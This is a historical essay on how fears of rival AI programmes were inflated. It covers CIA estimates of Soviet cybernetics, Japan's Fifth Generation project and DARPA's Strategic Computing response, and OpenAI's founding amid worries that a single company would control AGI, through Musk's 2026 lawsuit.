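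They concluded that Soviet AI research was about as advanced as American research, in both theory and hardware, and would probably progress at least as fast. They thought important theoretical results were highly probable within five years. They found the Soviets strong in pattern recognition, where researchers had made original theoretical contributions and built several kinds of device. Soviet work on machines that could plan or infer general rules from examples was at a very early stage, but the West had made little progress there either.

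Much of this was reasonable. The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians, and the study describes a Moscow conference in June 1962 where about a thousand specialists debated whether machines could think. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the most eminent mathematicians, held that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being. Viktor Glushkov, a leading Ukrainian computer scientist, thought a machine could become smarter than a person or a group of people, but never smarter than human society as a whole.

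A country can match another in published theory and still be far behind in computing. The study excluded conventional digital computing and the direct computer control of industrial processes, so its finding of parity was weak evidence that the Soviet Union could build the automated economy that had frightened Schlesinger. The analysts gave one sentence to the gap between theory and practice, predicting that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once theorists had produced designs.

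The analysts also wrote in the preface that if AI greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy, it would obviously help "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". A government that makes most of a country's economic decisions has more use for a decision-making machine than one that leaves them to thousands of separate firms. To benefit, it also needs the power to make its officials install the machine and feed it accurate figures.

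### What existed in Moscow

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was meant to develop the national system, opened in Moscow in 1963. Baltic Worlds sets what CIA reports said about the network against the institute's actual circumstances:

| CIA report | What the CIA described | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | A site in Moscow for the system's headquarters, with architects and engineers drawing up plans | Staff in a few crowded rooms with no computer; the institute's new building was finished only in the mid-1970s |
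| 1965 | Regional computer centres that would be linked by 1967 | The institute's first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, which arrived in 1967 and went into a local high school |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres that might become parts of the network | Centres that rarely had more than one machine and had no links to one another |

The institute's Ural computer was too weak for serious work, so the staff connected it to a better machine at their Leningrad branch. These two computers formed the institute's first "network". All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge", and a champagne bottling plant was the only modern automated plant he could find.

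Besides the shortage of machines, the network faced resistance from the officials who had to approve it. They controlled the information about what each factory was doing, and a network that showed it to Moscow would have weakened them. The Nottingham knitters had used hammers to resist a machine that threatened them, while the Soviet ministries called for more reviews, delaying and revising the reform until it died. The Ministry of Defense, which was building its own network, refused to share it with the economists. It argued that the military already got all the money it asked for and would lose by associating with people who got none.

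In the 1970s the Soviet government did put computers into economic management, but each ministry built its own incompatible system. The number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or roughly 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than sixty signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Nautilus attributes this partly to officials using computers to protect their own power. The Soviet state was much less monolithic than the CIA supposed, and the rivalry within it kept computers from strengthening the central government.

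Western policy also held Soviet computing back. The United States and its allies had export controls that banned the sale of computers to communist countries or required a license for it. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, describes how Soviet leaders decided in 1967 to import and copy foreign computers because Western models were by then far better. Three years earlier, the CIA had found rough parity in AI research. Cappiello argues that the export controls helped to widen the gap in computers and that American policymakers underestimated how well they were working. Her evidence for the second point is only suggestive, because the relevant American files are heavily redacted.

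### How the analysts went wrong

The CIA's basic mistake was to read the ambitions of enthusiastic Soviet cyberneticists as a programme the state had already committed to. The cyberneticists wrote about the planned network in the future tense, and they had good reason to make it sound grand, because they were competing for money and had only recently escaped an official campaign against their subject.

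Soviet writing on cybernetics was easy to mistake for a statement of government plans. Censors controlled what appeared in print, so an approved book looked official, and the Party Program did endorse cybernetics. But the government could publish an endorsement without acting on it. Budgets, buildings and deliveries of computers would have been better evidence of what it meant to do, and the CIA had little to report on those.

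The analysts also took ambiguous facts as confirmation. In the 1964 study, they treated the unusual freedom of Soviet debate about AI as proof of how much the regime valued the research. But a government might equally allow free debate on a subject because it contained few secrets worth keeping. In other reports the CIA described a unified programme, but Peters shows that the leading cyberneticists couldn't agree on what cybernetics was. Kolmogorov based it on information, others preferred set theory, algebraic logic or networks of probable causes, and one scientist jokingly used the word to mean a mess.

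The same documents sometimes contained better judgements. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) called the Unified Information Network the most significant planned application of the year, counted more than 100 new computer centres, and described a marked acceleration in Soviet efforts in its summary. But it also acknowledged that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" and that their best new computer would take some years to become widely available.

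Soviet scientists had earlier treated American interest in cybernetics as evidence of its value, just as Americans now treated Soviet interest. In a Moscow lecture in 1954, the philosopher Ernest Kolman defended cybernetics by arguing that capitalist countries would not waste enormous sums on nonsense.

This fits the definition of threat inflation, but nothing in the record suggests that Ford was lying. He believed cybernetics could transform a society, so he naturally feared it when the Soviet Union seemed to have adopted it.

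### Who gained from the scare

The clearest gains were modest. The President took notice of Ford's subject, and in August 1964 Ford became one of the first directors of the American Society for Cybernetics. He did not owe that post entirely to the scare, because the society grew out of a discussion group that had been meeting in Washington since the late 1950s (Umpleby, *ASC History*). Researchers also supplied the explanations the military wanted. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, Levien and Maron (1964) wrote *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union*, an introduction to the subject for readers without scientific training, including officials and officers.

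American AI researchers gained much more, though the scare may not have been the reason. Starting in 1963, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon office that paid for speculative research, generously funded AI at MIT and elsewhere. Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, remembered the arrangement as "heaven". There were no committees, and for several years he never had to choose between two projects because he could afford both.

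The timing and the personal connections both fit. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office, also worked part-time for Wiesner and had collaborated closely with Rosenblith and Miller of the cybernetics panel, so he must have known about the alarm. Pentagon officials worried about self-teaching Soviet computers might well have been more willing to pay for American ones.

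The evidence that the scare caused ARPA's spending on computing is nevertheless weak. Licklider had set out his plan for people and computers to work together in a 1960 article, before the scare began, and he took charge of ARPA's computing programme at the start of October 1962, two weeks before Ford spoke at McNamara's house. He later said the spending was for military command, because officers needed immediate answers from a computer and most machines of the time processed jobs in batches. The panel that examined the claims of a Soviet threat had also rejected them, so the experts closest to Licklider were not urging him to hurry.

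American cyberneticists did not prosper, which suggests that fear of Soviet cybernetics did not drive the funding. Heinz von Foerster, one of the best known, recalled that officials wanted to be rid of the field as fast as they could. Baltic Worlds suggests that the scare had made the word "cybernetics" sound communist. AI researchers prospered partly because they used many of the same ideas under a different label.

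The cybernetics scare probably did no more than make a few officials readier to approve what Licklider already wanted. Baltic Worlds, which draws on a search of the presidential archives, includes no budget request or internal memo that cited the Soviet programme as a reason to fund Project MAC, ARPA's main computing project at MIT. Such a document would change this conclusion. A broader fear of Soviet technology did matter, because the Eisenhower administration created ARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

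ARPA's computer network, the ARPANET, went online in 1969 and later grew into the internet. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, credits the American success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration. Soviet attempts to build a national network failed repeatedly between 1959 and 1989. Ford had predicted in 1964 that information technology would become a field of international competition within fifteen years. It did, and the United States, which he thought was neglecting the field, won.

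### The missile gap

The officials who heard Ford had just lived through a similar alarm. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it was building such missiles much faster than the United States. In a 1960 intelligence estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird and Bird observe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest figures came from the service most likely to benefit from them, and that every estimate was too high. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was ahead.

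Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. The cybernetics estimates were harder to disprove. Satellites could not show that the Soviet Union had no plan to automate its economy, and the network's supporters were not bluffing as Khrushchev was, since they hoped to build it. A specialist could still have tested the estimates by asking how many computers the Soviet Union had and who was allowed to use them.

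The missile gap also had much larger consequences. The alarm after 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, whereas the cybernetics scare produced an unfinished review and a series of reports. In the missile debate, the CIA's estimate had fallen between those of the services, and its satellites helped to correct the Air Force's. On cybernetics, the CIA's own analysts raised the alarm, and outside scientists had to correct them.

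## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

In October 1981, fifteen years after the American alarm over Soviet cybernetics had faded, the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japan was a far more plausible rival in computing than the Soviet Union had been. Its companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade and had also taken the lead in car production. The project also had a budget, a staff and an office.

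The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) promised about $450 million in seed money and expected the participating companies to match or double it. Its research centre, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), opened in Tokyo in April 1982, backed by eight electronics companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty researchers for three years each, mainly from those companies, and insisted that all be under 35. Engineers had distinguished the first four generations of computers mostly by their components, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. MITI wanted the fifth to differ in what it could do, such as hold a conversation, understand speech and pictures, and draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

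### A bet on logic

ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer finds an answer by looking for a proof. In an ordinary program, the programmer instead lists steps for the computer to carry out in order. Suppose a programmer enters two facts, that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Clara, and one rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Clara's grandparent is, the computer looks for Clara's parent and finds Ben, then looks for Ben's parent and finds Anna. The programmer never wrote a procedure for finding grandparents, and the computer can also use the same three lines to find Anna's grandchildren.

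Each step in such a proof is a logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines by how many inferences they could make in a second. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines, 1984) gives the targets. A first machine, working through one step at a time, would make 30,000 inferences a second by the end of 1983, and a later one would ultimately make a billion, about 33,000 times as many.

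Much of that increase would have to come from parallel processing, which uses many processors at once. Ordinary programs are hard to divide among processors because each step may depend on the one before. A logic program leaves more of the order open. If both of Clara's parents are on file, one processor can look for her father's parents while another looks for her mother's. Warren (1982), in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, assessed the project and the reactions to it within about a year of the announcement. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, welcomed the choice because logic programs had more potential for parallel work. He was hardly neutral, since he had invented logic programming with Alain Colmerauer of Marseilles.

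The project could fail in several ways. Much of what people know might be impossible to write down as rules, or the processors might sit idle waiting for one another's results. Ordinary computers might improve so fast that nobody would want a special machine by the time it was ready.

### Knowledge as wealth

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published a book that treated the project as a contest for national power. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject such as medical diagnosis. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they argued that wealth had once depended on land, labour and capital but would now depend on knowledge. Most workers in rich countries already handled information, so reasoning machines would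 make them more productive. The machines would also improve everything else a country produced by bringing more knowledge to its design and manufacture. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that whoever led in this technology could turn a small advantage into a decisive one in any competition. They wrote that Japan had a plan to take the lead, while the United States had none, although it had pioneered the technology.

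The book's alarm impressed its reviewers, who may have shared it. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote in the New York Times that the book pointed "with a trembling finger" at Japan's plans. Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984), described it as a call to arms and noted that Clive Sinclair, a leading British computer maker, had recommended it to anyone concerned with computers in Britain.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that Japan's lead would last. If Japan could overtake the country that had pioneered AI within ten years, the United States could presumably have caught up in turn. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also said little about who in Japan would benefit, beyond predicting that knowledge would be for sale and within everybody's reach. They wrote mainly about what the country would gain.

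Feigenbaum and McCorduck found some grounds for doubt when they visited ICOT in August 1982. Forty people sat at long tables with a couple of Apple II home computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. More equipment was due within a month. A minority of the staff came from firms that had lent them only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to embarrass Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported all this, but they put more weight on Fuchi's drive and on what they saw as a national passion for knowledge.

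John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who also worked at Stanford, was much less alarmed when he reviewed the book for Reason (1983). He considered parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would build them. He doubted that it would reach its larger goals in ten years, because some of them required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, he was told that nobody was. He also objected to talk of a "battle to the death" that only one country's computer industry could survive.

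McCarthy warned against answering Japan with a single government plan. The engineers of the Apollo moon programme knew from the start what they needed, so they could cut everything that did not serve their plan. But nobody knew which research would matter for AI, and the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted. He recalled that the integrated circuits of the 1980s came from an approach the American government had declined to support in 1960.

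### What DARPA wanted and what Congress feared

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), as ARPA had been called since 1972, already wanted more money for computing. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought the budget cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of work, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that his proposal reached the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding and never gave the historians full access to its files, so they relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home.

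Kahn wanted to pay for research and let the uses emerge. Cooper knew that Congress and the armed services would want to know what they were buying, and he sent the proposal back several times. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. By May 1983 the justification was the Soviet Union instead. The proposed research hardly changed, and in every version it was mainly chips, computer design and AI. This is good evidence that DARPA had its own reasons for the programme.

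The final plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, dated October 1983, proposed about $600 million for its first phase, beginning with $50 million in the first year. It included one application for each military service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. These applications were very ambitious. The planners estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and applied rules 7,000 times a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied them 50 to 100 times a second.

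Japan was the most persuasive part of the case for the programme in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration and DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He compared the danger to computing with what had happened to American car makers, and recommended that DARPA spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested. Feigenbaum testified to Congress and suggested DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the bodies that could respond. President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme on 8 December 1983.

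Cooper and Kahn did not share this fear. They had visited Japan and concluded that it was far behind the United States in computers and AI and was taking the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted that he had gone there to collect material for his case. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

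John Ford of the CIA had apparently believed his warnings about Soviet cybernetics, but Cooper, by his own account, deliberately exaggerated the Japanese threat. He said this about ten years later, when it was easy to claim that he had never taken the Fifth Generation seriously, but Battista's complaint in 1983 that DARPA seemed indifferent supports his account. Others were sincerely worried about the Japanese project, including Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, and Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory and recalled telephoning people and "screaming" about it.

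Even without Japan, DARPA would probably have had a computing programme, since Kahn wanted one and the Reagan administration was raising military spending. It might have been smaller or started later. Fear of Japan also explains little of what the programme promised. DARPA chose the military applications to win over the Pentagon and Congress, neither of which could judge research on chip design.

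### Companies and governments copy the rival

American companies began to respond before DARPA had a plan. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company owned jointly by its members. Members paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research to support. MCC kept the patents, but for three years it licensed each one only to the companies that had paid for the research behind it. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. In Reason, McCarthy approved of MCC because private companies were at last paying for basic research that had depended almost entirely on the government.

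Competitors who do research together may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. IBM and AT&T declined to join MCC, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently been investigating them. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which gave joint research ventures some protection. A company that won an antitrust case could normally collect three times its losses, but it could collect only the losses themselves from a registered venture. More than 173 groups of companies had registered by 1991. The law gave firms in many industries a lasting benefit, regardless of how the Fifth Generation turned out. The question of when rivals may cooperate came up again in 2026, when an AI company asked for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with its competitors.

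Japan had invited Britain to take part in its project, and a delegation of British officials, academics and business people attended the conference of October 1981. Britain instead set up its own Alvey Programme, which funded research in information technology, including knowledge engineering, from 1984 to 1990. The European Community started a similar programme called ESPRIT. *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT as responses to what people called "Japan's challenge". MCC's founders admired how MITI brought companies together, and wanted some of the same advantages without government direction.

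### Computer scientists object

Most computer scientists welcomed DARPA's money, but its purpose disturbed some of them. In October 1981 a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, began an electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which became a formal organisation in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced his plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Its leading members included Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer, and Terry Winograd, a pioneer of programs that handle ordinary language.

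CPSR made two main objections to Strategic Computing. The first was that the programme would lead to "killer robots". The driverless vehicle was officially for reconnaissance, but the army might later arm it, and software would then have to tell enemies from friendly soldiers and children. The second was that computers were too unreliable for such decisions, above all in nuclear war. Nobody knew how to write such large programs without errors, and people would have only minutes to correct a mistake. The objections make opposite assumptions about whether the machines would work, but both apply if an army uses a weapon before it is reliable.

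In a message to an online discussion group, Newman (1983) objected that America had worse priorities than Japan. He quoted Tohru Moto-oka, a leader of the Japanese project, who hoped to make small firms more productive, save energy, help an ageing society and translate languages. He contrasted this with a passage by Cooper and Kahn about a pilot's assistant that would prepare weapons against enemy aircraft. The contrast was real, but both passages came from people seeking support for a programme, so they are better evidence of what each government wanted to hear than of what the researchers would build.

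Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing was a hidden part of the missile defence plan, as many critics suspected. DARPA's plan did list missile defence among the tasks that needed automation, and Cooper linked the two more than once before Congress. When two senators asked him whether a president would have time to decide before the system fired, Cooper lost his temper, and one of the senators, Joseph Biden, said he did not want the missile programme in Cooper's hands. But Cooper privately thought missile defence would not work, and he moved as much of it as he could out of DARPA.

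Some of the Pentagon's own advisers also had doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, served on a panel that reviewed the programme and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. His dissent appeared in December 1984, after the work had begun. Neither his dissent nor CPSR's opposition stopped the programme. CPSR's opposition even improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of robot weapons.

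### How the two programmes ended

In October 1989 ICOT brought one of its machines to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* reports that the computer was the size of two refrigerators and could not talk, and that project leaders admitted they had not made the advances in AI they originally expected. The machine had 16 processors. ICOT had also built one with 64, which it said was too heavy to bring, but the original promise was 1,000. Fuchi now said the main goal was parallel processing. Argonne's scientists thought the Japanese had pioneered parts of the field, and praised them for publishing all their results. The project continued into an eleventh year, and it advanced research on logic programming but failed commercially.

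Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it. It never produced the general machine intelligence in its plan, and its three original applications had mixed results:

| Application | What DARPA planned in 1983 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless land vehicle | Travel 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it; a research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University carried on and far surpassed anything available in 1983 |
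| Pilot's assistant | Help with navigation, communication, tactics and the aircraft's systems | Some useful parts, before DARPA cancelled it |
| Naval battle management | Assess both sides' forces, suggest and simulate attacks, and explain its advice | Two expert systems that the navy used for planning and analysis |

Other parts of the programme did better. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. According to one account reported by Roland and Shiman, software for planning military transport performed so well in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. MOSIS, a service Kahn had started before the Fifth Generation, let university researchers design their own chips and have samples within weeks. DARPA also helped show that computers with very many processors could do practical work, although they remained hard to program.

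By then DARPA had quietly given up machine intelligence for fast parallel computing, much as ICOT had. McCarthy's forecast for the Japanese project also fit the American one. Money could produce faster machines on a fairly predictable schedule, but it could not produce the discoveries that general intelligence required on such a schedule.

### Who gained, and whether Japan was a real threat

Computer researchers gained the most. The programme brought new money and took none from existing computing projects, so hardly anyone in the field had reason to oppose it. At a 1985 conference, one participant said it was already a success because "We've got the money". Laboratories at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere could train more students and buy better equipment.

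Companies also gained, some only briefly. Expert-system firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp won contracts, as did Martin Marietta, an aerospace company new to this kind of research. DARPA favoured two makers of parallel computers, Intel and the start-up Thinking Machines, and by 1993 the two held about two-thirds of the market. Congress's auditors criticised DARPA that year for neglecting their competitors and spending too much on hardware. The official responsible lost his post, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt a year later. The armed services received some useful software but not the autonomous machines planned in 1983.

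Japan's electronics industry was strong. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985) that Japanese companies made half of the integrated circuits in the supercomputers of Cray, the leading American maker. Fujitsu and Hitachi had already introduced their own supercomputers, and NEC planned to deliver one in 1985. American officials had reason to worry that the country's most powerful computers would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

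Gaines explained at the time that the Fifth Generation had little to do with this. MITI was funding two separate projects. One, which began in January 1982, aimed to build very fast machines for scientific calculation and competed directly with Cray. The other was the Fifth Generation, run by ICOT. Newspapers often confused the two, so ICOT seemed to have the industrial strength of the supercomputer project, and the supercomputer project seemed to aim at thinking machines. Gaines also thought Japan had an ordinary commercial reason to want computers that anybody could use, because its factories, like those elsewhere, would soon make more chips than business customers could absorb, and only households could buy the surplus.

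Americans therefore had good reason to worry about Japanese memory chips and supercomputers, but not about a forty-person institute for logic programming. Some of the American response addressed the real problem. In 1979, two years before Japan's announcement, the Pentagon had begun a $320.5 million programme to improve military chips, and DARPA later shared the cost of Sematech, a consortium that American chip makers formed to slow their loss of sales to Japan. Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead over Japan in AI, where the warnings had been most dramatic, grew during the ten years of Strategic Computing. They give the programme only part of the credit, because MCC, Sematech, the chip and computer makers and Microsoft also contributed, and the Japanese may have chosen the wrong approach from the start.

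## OpenAI's founding and the fear that one company would control AI

In the 1980s, American computer scientists feared Japan as a rival. By 2015, some of the best-connected people in Silicon Valley were more worried about an American company, Google, which had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, feared what would happen if Google were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In December 2015, they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory that planned to give its research away. Their co-founders included the engineer Greg Brockman and the former Google researcher Ilya Sutskever.

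The founders' private emails became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, gathers the court exhibits, and OpenAI (2024) published its own selection as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The two sides chose which emails to release, so some that helped neither may be missing. But the founders wrote them to each other at the time, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders feared than anything they said later. The two collections' versions of the most important email differ by a few words, but not in the passages about control.

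### The fear of DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the race argument, with a company instead of a foreign country as the rival. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world.

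A month later Altman proposed a governing board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Although this first plan was meant to keep a few people from controlling AGI, these five would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious how to use it for the good of the world. Musk agreed.

By the launch, the founders had a broader remedy. Altman's draft of the announcement promised to spread AI technology as widely as possible, so that it would "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Brockman's reasoning, which he gave in March 2016, was that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

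The founders privately doubted that openness would always be wise. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed, reasoning that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and the last steps came quickly, open research would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

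The founders had good evidence that Google was ahead, since it had far more money, computers and researchers, but much less evidence about what it intended. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he gave no grounds for this. He also wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, which may be a sensible rule for running a company but leads anyone who follows it to inflate threats.

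AI researchers were the first to gain from the rivalry. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining OpenAI, and the new laboratory raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after it opened.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI could be a counterweight to Google only if it kept up, and in 2017 this began to look very expensive. Sutskever explained in June that a large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. He thought AGI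 might take up to $10 billion of hardware.

The founders concluded that they would need investors. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project at an unknown later date. The founders had discussed giving up the nonprofit structure eight days earlier, so China was an extra argument for a change they already wanted.

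The founders could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected his influence to fall quickly to about a quarter as the board grew to 12 or 16 members.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this was a mistake. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and so they objected to any arrangement that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, and they did not accuse him of planning to, but they worried that he would change his mind once the company was close to building it, when nobody could make him give up control. They also admitted that they had not raised the matter earlier because they stood to make money.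 They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals.

Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and suggested a major expansion of Tesla's AI work instead. He left OpenAI's board the next month.

### The charter and the money

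In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter named no outside judge of what counted as undue concentration, so the promise depended on who ran OpenAI.

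OpenAI gave up open publication first. In 2019 it delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it, and in 2023 it did not disclose the size of GPT-4. Sutskever had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, but by the time it did, secrecy also had a commercial use. OpenAI released open-weight models again in 2025, though not its strongest ones.

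In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman later told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital, and that the board could still cancel all the shares if safety required it.

In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft agreed to drop the promotion and let either side leave at any time. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its main supplier of computing. By then OpenAI needed far more computing and could no longer leave so easily.

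Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 after disagreements over the company's direction. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Anthropic became another competitor at the frontier, but it also needed computing power, and its backers came to include Amazon and Google, the company that Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to oppose.

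In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever offered to make themselves "easily firable". The nonprofit's board used its power to fire executives in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had the legal right to fire him but could not run a laboratory without staff or computers.

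In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's board. Ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. By late 2026 the foundation held 22.5 percent of the company, Microsoft 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. If AGI proved enormously profitable, most of the gain would have gone to the nonprofit under the cap, but its shares now entitle it to less than a quarter.

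### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI replied with emails from 2017, when Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman also accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. Even if Musk had that motive, his claim that OpenAI broke its promises could still be true.

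The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

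Musk said he would appeal, although the judge suggested that he would have difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes law professor Shari Diamond as saying that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The 2026 verdict concerned only the time limit for suing, so an appeal that reopened the case might test the promises of 2015.

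### Several companies at the frontier

Neither Google nor any one person has sole control of the most capable AI. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the leading developers. They say others, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, consistently publish models that would have been among the best six months earlier.

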